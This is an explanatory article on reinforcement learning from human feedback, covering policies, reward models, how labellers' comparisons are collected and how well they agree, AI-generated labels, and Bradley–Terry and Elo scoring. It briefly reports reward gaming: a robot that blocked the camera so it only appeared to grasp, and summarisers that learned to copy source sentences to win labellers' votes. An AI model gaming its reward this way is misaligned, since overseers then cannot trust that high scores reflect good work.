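# Training language models with a reward model: human comparisons, preference scores and PPO with a KL penalty

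## What the pipeline does and why it uses comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these picks to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting version. The method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games in 2017, was first applied to large pretrained language models in 2019 and became famous with ChatGPT.

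### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the response $y$. If the model gives the first token of a two-token response a probability of 0.8, and the second a probability of 0.75 given the first, then the response has probability $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for *policy*, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Here the action is a response, and the policy is the language model in training.

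Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the model can give only three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of responses, but with three we can do the arithmetic by hand. Developers freeze a copy of the model in this state and call it the *reference model*. The policy starts with the same probabilities, and training changes them.

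Those starting probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with pretraining only, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages, answered in two sentences.

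Supervised fine-tuning achieves much of this. People write good responses to sample prompts, and the model is trained to imitate them, still by predicting the next token. But imitation has faults, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists several. The training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. And when the model writes on its own, it can produce text unlike its training examples, where quality drops. In the small example, training on a demonstration of answer C raises C's probability and reduces the total left for A and B, but gives the model no information about whether A is much worse than B.

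Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own responses instead. The policy produces a response, the response earns a number called a reward, and training makes well-rewarded responses more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. The aim is the highest average reward, which in the example is

$$0.6\,r(A) + 0.3\,r(B) + 0.1\,r(C)$$

at the start, and rises as probability moves towards whichever answer has the highest $r$. Nobody has to write the best answer. It only has to turn up now and then among the samples, as C does about one time in ten.

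Stiennon and colleagues provide the clearest early evidence that training on human comparisons can produce better results than imitating human examples. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to choose between the models' summaries and those the posters had written. People preferred a supervised model's summaries 43% of the time, and preferred those of a model a tenth of its size, trained on human comparisons, 61% of the time. Some of this advantage came from the comparison-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points, but the larger comparison-trained model still won about 65% of the time.

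### Why people compare

This training needs a reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for most of what people ask of a language model. Even physical tricks are hard to specify. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a formula to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The formula worked, but they found the backflip less elegant than one learned from about 900 human judgements, which took under an hour to give. Summarisation already had a standard formula, ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues trained against ROUGE, people liked the summaries less than those produced by training against a reward model.

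Having people write a good demonstration of every answer would be slow and expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that tone, politeness and creativity rarely have one correct response to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to choose between two candidates than to write the ideal one. According to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an agent that only imitates also cannot significantly exceed human performance. To get past this limit, that paper used demonstrations first and then comparisons, the same order as in the language model pipeline.

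The pipeline asks people to compare outputs rather than score them, mainly because people score inconsistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent absolute scores, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the same problem with text. It is less clear whether comparisons also teach a reward model better. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge that could report exact reward totals. Learning from comparisons worked much better on robot control, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. The simulated judge made no mistakes, so these tests leave out human inconsistency, the main reason for using comparisons.

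The pipeline uses a second network to predict people's judgments because paying people to judge all of the policy's behavior directly would cost too much. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a learned reward cuts the human work by a factor of roughly 1,000.

A comparison still records only what looked better to the person making it. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed that case by drawing thick lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

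### One pass through the loop

Developers start with a policy trained by supervised fine-tuning, set aside the reference copy, and sample responses to prompts. In the three-answer example, two independent samples are the same answer 46% of the time. They are A and B 36% of the time, A and C 12%, and B and C 6%. So people will learn a lot about A and B but little about C, however good or bad C is.

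Labellers, the people paid to make comparisons, then choose between the sampled responses. The reward model trains on their choices until the response they picked tends to get the higher score. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt is meaningful. The reward model is useful because it also scores responses no labeller has seen, though those scores can be wrong.

To train the policy, the reward model scores its answers to prompts, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts its probabilities in limited steps. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the reference model. Labellers take no part in this stage. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model, all with labellers' work attached, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning.

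The developers can stop there or repeat the process. If training has raised C's probability, C appears more often in a new batch of samples, so the next comparisons provide more information about it. In practice, teams have repeated the loop less regularly than diagrams of it suggest. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected used outputs from their supervised models, and only some used outputs from models already trained with PPO.

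### From simulated robots to language models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning a reward from human preferences. They claimed as their own contribution scaling the idea up to deep networks and much more complex behaviour. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert. On the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because the labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which the score did not.

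The penalty for drifting came from a separate line of research. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, started with a network trained on melodies, whose tunes tended to wander, and rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory. They doubted that the rules captured everything that makes a tune good, so they also penalised the network for diverging from a fixed copy of the original, a technique called KL control. Listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied KL control to chatbots, with rewards based on people's reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation. They thought that asking people to label good responses by hand would not scale.

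Ziegler and colleagues adopted the KL penalty but still asked people to label by hand. They used GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's output to the original model's 86% of the time. For summarisation, they used 60,000 comparisons, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

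Most later work refers to the pipeline behind InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, as the standard recipe. Its best-known result is that labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That result reflects both supervised fine-tuning and training on human comparisons. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of the time against the team's own supervised baseline, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added.

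### The pipeline's place in 2026

RLHF is now one part of the training that follows pretraining. The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), it is standard to include a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can verify or a judge can grade against written criteria.

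Some developers leave out the reward model when a program can check the answers. DeepSeek did so in January 2025 for R1-Zero, a model trained to reason. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's stated concern about reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without giving good answers. The Mellum 2 team had a program to check the answers to every training prompt and, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, saw no reason to add a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the training signal. Checkable rewards have also replaced some training by imitation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that training with these rewards matched or beat heavy supervised fine-tuning in every domain tested.

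Conversation has no such checker, so training for it still relies on human preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained on checkable rewards in 21 environments, then on software engineering, and finished with a separate RLHF stage meant to improve the quality of interaction, using a reward model trained on human preference data. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA ran the two kinds of reinforcement learning together, sending each sample to a checking program or a reward model as appropriate. It also trained a separate "alignment teacher" for the Super model, mainly by RLHF. In the last phase, it trained the final Super model to match this teacher's token probabilities on 20% to 30% of the prompts.

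Some recipes now rely less on human labor and use different kinds of reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new labels and trained against a reward model that others had released. *GLM-5* (2026) combined fixed rules with two kinds of reward model and added expert-written answers as examples of style. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) went furthest. It dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, and had the policy network itself judge responses against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. Some recipes have also moved away from PPO. DeepSeek-V4, Mellum 2 and Nemotron 3 Super all trained with versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a later, related method. Companies that don't publish their recipes may work differently.

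## How people's comparisons are collected

A comparison is one judgement that, for a given prompt, one response is better than another. It doesn't record how much better that response is, or how good either one is. A labeller who prefers answer C to answer A as an explanation of why the sky is blue may think both answers are good or both are terrible, and the comparison would be the same.

### Ratings, choices and rankings

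Labellers could judge the answers in other ways. In an absolute rating, a labeller gives each answer a separate score, for instance 5 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C on a scale from 1 to 10. In a best-of-several choice, the labeller sees all the answers and picks the best. Picking C gives two comparisons, C over A and C over B, but leaves the order of A and B unknown. A full ranking of C, then A, then B gives all three comparisons.

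Choosing the best of $K$ answers gives $K-1$ comparisons, while ranking them all gives $K(K-1)/2$. With four answers, ranking gives six comparisons instead of three, and with nine it gives 36 instead of eight. The extra comparisons take little extra time because the labeller reads the prompt only once. But they aren't independent, since a labeller who misunderstands the prompt may get most of the 36 wrong.

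Ziegler and colleagues began with ratings from 1 to 10, which look more informative than any of these methods because they also show how good each answer is. They gave ratings up, partly because two good labellers often used the scale differently. Suppose a generous labeller would give A a 7 and C a 9, and a strict one would give A a 4 and C a 6. Both prefer C, but if the generous labeller rates only A and the strict one rates only C, A gets a 7 and C gets a 6, which is the wrong order. The researchers tried to put everyone on a common scale, but the relation between two people's scores was noisy.

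The scores also drifted during training because labellers got used to the changing policy's new samples and adjusted their standards. A 7 early in the project didn't mean the same as a 7 later on. Ratings also made careless work hard to spot. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a worker could get past the quality filter by answering 7 every time.

Some researchers still collect ratings. For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset released in 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 people in the US score responses on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, using five-point scales. Each person rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, which made the two scores more consistent but also meant that the ratings involved some comparison. The team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises larger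 disagreements more. Clearer guidelines, repeated human review and the removal of unreliable annotators raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. The team and its vendor discarded about half of all the annotations in the process. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the usual practice now as training on comparisons and keeping ratings as supplementary data.

### Picking the best of four

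After dropping ratings, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four responses, since offering four made better use of the time spent reading each prompt. They hired the labellers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gave them only a few lines of instructions. For Reddit posts, the instructions described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that included information that wasn't in the post. The researchers added about 100 examples that they had answered themselves.

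Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers. It used questions on which several of them agreed as hidden tests, mixed with the real questions it sent to freelancers. It kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and removed those who did badly.

To measure agreement, the researchers sent 5% of the questions to five labellers each. Two labellers picked the same response 38% of the time when choosing the happiest continuation of a story and 46% of the time when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post. Random picking would give 25%. (The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the breakdown in its appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labellers and gives 44% and 38% for researchers with labellers.)

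The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than 60% of the time, so the task itself caused much of the disagreement. Labellers often had to compare four summaries with different faults and decide which fault mattered least. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary might be better, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

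The team was retraining its reward model as the labels came in, so it needed them quickly, which made quality control harder. By the time Scale identified a worker whose labels were poor, some of them might already have been used to train the reward model.

### The copied summaries

The results showed the problem with these labels. On Reddit posts, the final model's summaries beat the human-written ones 96% of the time, by majority vote of three labellers on each of 1,024 posts. On news articles they won 84% of the time. But the model had learned to copy, and it took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. A rule that copied the first three sentences did at least as well against human writers, winning 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

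This preference was partly reasonable, because copied sentences are usually true and the labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had learned by imitating human summaries. The imitating model paraphrased more, but it swapped names and merged separate events.

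That explains why labellers preferred copies to bad paraphrases, but not why they preferred copies to summaries written by the people who wrote the posts. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their labellers rewarded something different from what the researchers had wanted the model to learn. They suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it is quick, but they didn't test this directly, for example by timing the labellers.

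Later work gives some support for this. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers much more closely, and those labellers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. On news articles, though, they still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers mostly agreed with them after checking by hand. The human summaries of news articles were originally bullet points, which may have made them harder to read. The earlier Reddit result therefore looks largely like a failure of labelling, while the earlier news result probably also reflects weak human summaries. This isn't a clean test, because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered their Reddit data for quality and length, so the two teams' data weren't identical.

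### Training labellers closely

Stiennon and colleagues designed their process to address this problem. They first did many comparisons themselves, hired a few people to do the same ones, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through two labelling companies and the freelancing platform Upwork, and paid them by the hour rather than per comparison.

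New labellers received paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style.

For each comparison, the labeller first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that readers miss once they have seen the post, because they fill in the gaps with what they already know. The labeller then read the post and chose a point on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare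 labellers and show them where they differed. Labellers could also discuss difficult cases in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

The team also checked whether labellers' standards drifted over the months. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from a fixed model and human-written ones, so a shift in labellers' preference between the two would have been a sign of changing standards. That preference stayed roughly constant.

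In one subset of the data, where both summaries came from the same small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices between two summaries would give 50% agreement. Across all the data used to train the reward model, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. When researchers talked a comparison over, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%, so many of their initial disagreements weren't fixed differences in taste.

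Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, because three labels could instead cover three different pairs.

### Choosing replies during a conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser design, used for an early Anthropic assistant. Workers wrote whatever they liked to the model, such as a question, a request for advice or a document to edit. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In a separate task about harm, they picked the worse reply. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Some workers could also rewrite a reply, and the team recorded the rewritten version as better than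 the original.

Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers invited US workers with the site's "Master" qualification and found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. They read samples of these people's conversations and kept the ones who wrote well and varied their topics, because they expected good writers to also be good judges of replies. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way and ended up with a core group of about 30.

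The researchers had tried more conventional checks. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, the people who raised difficult topics tended to get low agreement scores, because choosing between two sophisticated replies is harder. Filtering on agreement would have penalised some of the most useful contributors. The models also kept changing, so a worker's scores couldn't be compared from month to month.

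This approach produced noisier labels. Workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, though the researchers suspected that the sample was unusually difficult. The largest reward model trained on the data agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. That can happen if individual mistakes partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, although mistakes that most workers share don't cancel out.

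Workers didn't always check the facts in the replies they compared. The team told them that lying isn't helpful, and in longer instructions warned them that the model invented websites and statistics and asked them to check specific claims. But the researchers didn't expect much checking, and workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. A subtle error in an account of an election takes much longer to find than a broken link, which takes one click, and a labeller who doesn't know the subject has no reason to suspect it.

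Pay may have contributed. Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, and Bai and colleagues noted that this encouraged quicker conversations, while hourly pay on Upwork made it easier to get careful ones. The team aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage and raised rates for tasks that took longer.

### Screening contractors and ranking many answers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put more effort into choosing people at the start. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, and wrote responses to delicate prompts for the researchers to grade. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the written responses.

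The contractors saw four to nine outputs for each prompt. They scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts. They then ranked all the outputs. Two contractors ordered a pair of outputs the same way 72.6% of the time. Members of a second group, hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't increase agreement, although its main purpose was to find people who would notice harmful content.

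The comparisons depended on the instructions as well as the labellers. While collecting training data, the team told labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truth and harmlessness first. The same careful labeller could therefore prefer a helpful answer containing a false claim to a cautious, accurate one in the training data, then make the opposite choice in the evaluation. Labellers also had to guess what the user had wanted, because other people had written most of the prompts.

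### What agreement rates measure

Agreement rates from different designs aren't directly comparable, because random choices would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. A rough correction is to divide the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance. For the 63% agreement reported by Bai and colleagues, this gives $(63-50)/(100-50)=26\%$.

| Study | Who agreed | Options | Agreement | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
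|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, story continuations | Two labellers | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, selected subset | Labeller and researcher | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | Labeller and researcher | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Bai and colleagues | Worker and researcher | 2 | 63% | 26% |
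| Ouyang and colleagues | Two labellers | 2 (from rankings) | 72.6% | 45% |

On this measure, the chat data from 2022 was about as noisy as the Reddit data from 2019. But the tasks were different, and agreement also depends heavily on which responses people see, so a team could raise its agreement rate just by showing people easier pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports two examples from Stiennon and colleagues' data, in which people split 11 to 11 on a pair of similar summaries and voted 22 to 0 on a pair with a clear difference in quality.

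Gooding and Mansoor tested how the level of agreement between people in the training comparisons affects a reward model. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, using those with the highest agreement for the first, the lowest for the second, a range of agreement levels for the third, and a random sample for the fourth. The model trained on the range predicted people's choices best, and the low-agreement model did clearly worst. Pairs with an obvious winner teach a reward model to reject bad writing, but it also has to learn finer distinctions. The experiment was small and covered only summaries.

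Teams disagree about how much to filter labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out low-confidence labels, or workers with poorer agreement, didn't improve their reward models. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues considered agreement crucial and discarded much of their data. With about 10,000 pairs, they trained a reward model that picked the better response 88.8% of the time on a standard benchmark. The same base model trained on Bai and colleagues' much larger dataset scored 73.9%. But HelpSteer2 also used responses from newer and stronger models, so the difference can't be attributed to better labels alone. Filtering probably matters more with 1,000 people hired through a vendor than with a few dozen whom the researchers have trained.

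### Ties and strength of preference

Two responses are often about equally good. Some interfaces let the labeller call a tie, while others force a choice but let the labeller mark it as weak. Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale with no middle and told workers to press a button near the centre when the replies were equally good or bad. They dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest alike. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in their rankings and also left the ties out of training.

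Dropping ties removes some noise but also loses information. If people find A and B equally good, a reward model should give them similar scores, and a dataset without ties contains less evidence of that. The finding that low-confidence labels were still worth keeping also suggests that ties contain useful information.

Ratings of preference strength share a problem with the abandoned 1–10 ratings, which is that different people can use the same scale differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark how much better one response was, from slightly better to much better. Annotators from Scale AI mostly chose the middle option, "better". Those from a second company, Translated, gave more hedged judgements, and their averages clustered around a tie. The two groups worked on different material, and the second group's prompts may have produced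 more similar responses. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues also thought that Scale might have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, in which case the recorded strength of a preference depends partly on who employed the annotator.

### Experts and large datasets

Labs still pay people for comparisons, and they increasingly look for specialists. HelpSteer3-Preference is one of the few recent human datasets whose makers published the data and the method. It has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and engineering answers, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in languages other than English. Three to five people compared each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two explaining their choice.

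Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to check facts on the web but banned them from using language models. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most with each other, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. They reported a weighted kappa of 0.89, but calculated it after removing much of the disagreement, so it measures agreement in the finished dataset rather than how often two experts initially agree.

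Less is public about the commercial side. Lambert calls data collection the most opaque part of training after pretraining. He reports that a typical contract costs about $500,000 and that buyers often throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Suppliers have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets. Contracts often restrict buyers from releasing the data. Recent figures for what labellers earn are scarce. The most direct evidence of how they see the work is OpenAI's anonymous survey of its InstructGPT contractors, which is old and small. Of the 19 who replied, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and 6 found the work repetitive.

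Companies also collect judgements from ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side, and other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On Arena, a public site, visitors compare answers from anonymous models and can declare a tie. Arena built a business on these comparisons and reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026. Users know what they wanted from their own question, which a paid labeller has to guess, but nobody trains users or checks their judgements.

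### Comparisons made by AI

The largest public datasets now depend mostly on AI labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million pairs, mainly by gathering public datasets and checking or relabelling them. People worked only on the first stage, where they judged some of about a million pairs.

Their annotators followed different rules from NVIDIA's. They could consult search engines and AI assistants, had to use a search engine for factual claims, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked. The team forbade them to rely entirely on a model and held them responsible for the final choice. It still counted the result as human annotation, which is defensible. These tools may well catch errors that a tired reader would miss, but annotators who have just read a chatbot's opinion no longer judge chatbots fully independently.

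The first stage ran in eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. The system then fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each pair the reward model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Several language models voted on the new pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. In the second stage, language models and the trained reward models processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no human involvement.

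Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs for training. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks. Even their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 on these benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. They removed parts of the process one at a time and found that both the human labels and using them to guide the AI were important.

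*TaP* (2025) provides more direct evidence by having people and language models label the same pairs. Two people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. A person and a model agreed about as often, and in the best case 90% of the time. By this test, replacing one of two human labellers with a model does not lower agreement. Two models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. They may agree because they are accurate or because they share biases, in which case a second model would catch few of the first one's mistakes.

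GPT-4 has a known bias toward its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Wang and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 picked the better response only 86% of the time on a common benchmark, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels. Even that figure may be too high, because GPT-4 had helped to decide the right answer for some of the benchmark's questions. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

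Some prompts yield comparisons without a human judge. For a mathematics problem, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For instruction following, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without that condition, and have a program confirm which response obeyed it. Lambert notes that in these narrow areas, automatic pairs can work better than pairs chosen for general quality.

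The evidence is weakest for specialist subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no study that measured how well a language model acting as a specialist matches the preferences of real ones. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had the strongest models, were still hiring human experts to label data.

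## From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry model and Elo

Comparisons give the winner of each pair, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual way to get that number is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

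$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. The logistic function, written $\sigma$, turns the lead into a probability, so the formula can also be written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Each extra point of lead multiplies the odds of winning by $e$, about 2.72.

### Fitting the scores

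Suppose labellers compare each pair of the three answers about the blue sky 100 times. B beats A 73 times, C beats B 73 times, and C beats A 88 times. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make these results most probable.

For any trial set of scores, the probability of all 300 results is the product of the probabilities of each one. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

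$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& 73\ln\sigma(r_B-r_A) + 27\ln\sigma(r_A-r_B) + 73\ln\sigma(r_C-r_B) \\ &+ 27\ln\sigma(r_B-r_C) + 88\ln\sigma(r_C-r_A) + 12\ln\sigma(r_A-r_C)\end{aligned}$$

At the maximum, the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to each score is zero. For $r_C$ this gives

$$\big[73 - 100\,\sigma(r_C - r_B)\big] + \big[88 - 100\,\sigma(r_C - r_A)\big] = 0$$

Each bracket is C's actual wins against one opponent minus its predicted wins. The best scores therefore give every answer as many predicted wins as it actually had: 161 for C, 100 for B and 39 for A. The data are symmetric, so B's score is halfway between A's and C's. If we set A's score to 0 and call B's score $d$, then C's score is $2d$. The condition for C becomes $\sigma(d) + \sigma(2d) = 1.61$, which gives $d = 0.995$, so the three scores are very close to 0, 1 and 2.

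These scores are estimates, and C's lead over A would typically vary by about 0.2 in either direction if labellers repeated the exercise. Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, points out that close contests are the most informative. A comparison between C and A provides less than half as much information as one between two evenly matched answers, because C usually wins. If C had won all 200 of its comparisons, it would have no best score, because raising its score would always improve the fit.

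Real preference data is much sparser than this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to fit its score separately. Developers instead train a neural network to predict scores from the text, using the same likelihood.

### What a score means

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its predictions. Scores of 100, 101 and 102 fit the example exactly as well as 0, 1 and 2. C's score of 2 therefore doesn't mean that C is a good answer. We also can't compare it with a score of 1 for an answer to a question about tax, because ordinary comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, and each prompt could have its own zero point.

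Sun and colleagues suggest also comparing answers to different prompts. In their simulations this produced better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar. But their judge was a computer program, and a person may find it hard to decide whether an explanation of the sky is better than a piece of tax advice.

Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. With scores of 0, 2 and 4, B would beat A 88% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's samples. Subtracting the mean had no effect on the predictions, but after dividing by the standard deviation, a gap of 1 no longer meant a 73% chance of winning.

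Ziegler and colleagues also needed a version of the formula for labellers who choose the best of four answers:

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

If we add a fourth answer, D, with a score of 0, a labeller should pick C 61% of the time, B 22%, and A and D 8% each. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Training maximises the average logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice. (Ziegler and colleagues print this quantity as a loss, which training would minimise, but leave out the minus sign.)

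The four-way formula assumes that the other options don't affect the odds between any two answers. This assumption fails when some answers are near-copies. If D were a copy of C, the formula would predict that labellers choose one of the two copies 80% of the time, up from 67% when the only options are A, B and C. But labellers who would have chosen B have no reason to switch because a second copy of C was added.

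### Elo

Elo is a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It uses the same curve as Bradley–Terry but different units, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

To convert between the two, set the odds equal. Bradley–Terry gives odds of $e^{r_A - r_B}$ and Elo gives $10^{(E_A - E_B)/400}$, so

$$E_A - E_B = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,(r_A - r_B) \approx 174\,(r_A - r_B)$$

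If we put A at 1000, B is at 1174 and C at 1347.

| Pair | Wins in 100 | Score gap | Elo gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 73 | 1 | 174 | 73.1% |
| C against B | 73 | 1 | 174 | 73.1% |
| C against A | 88 | 2 | 347 | 88.1% |

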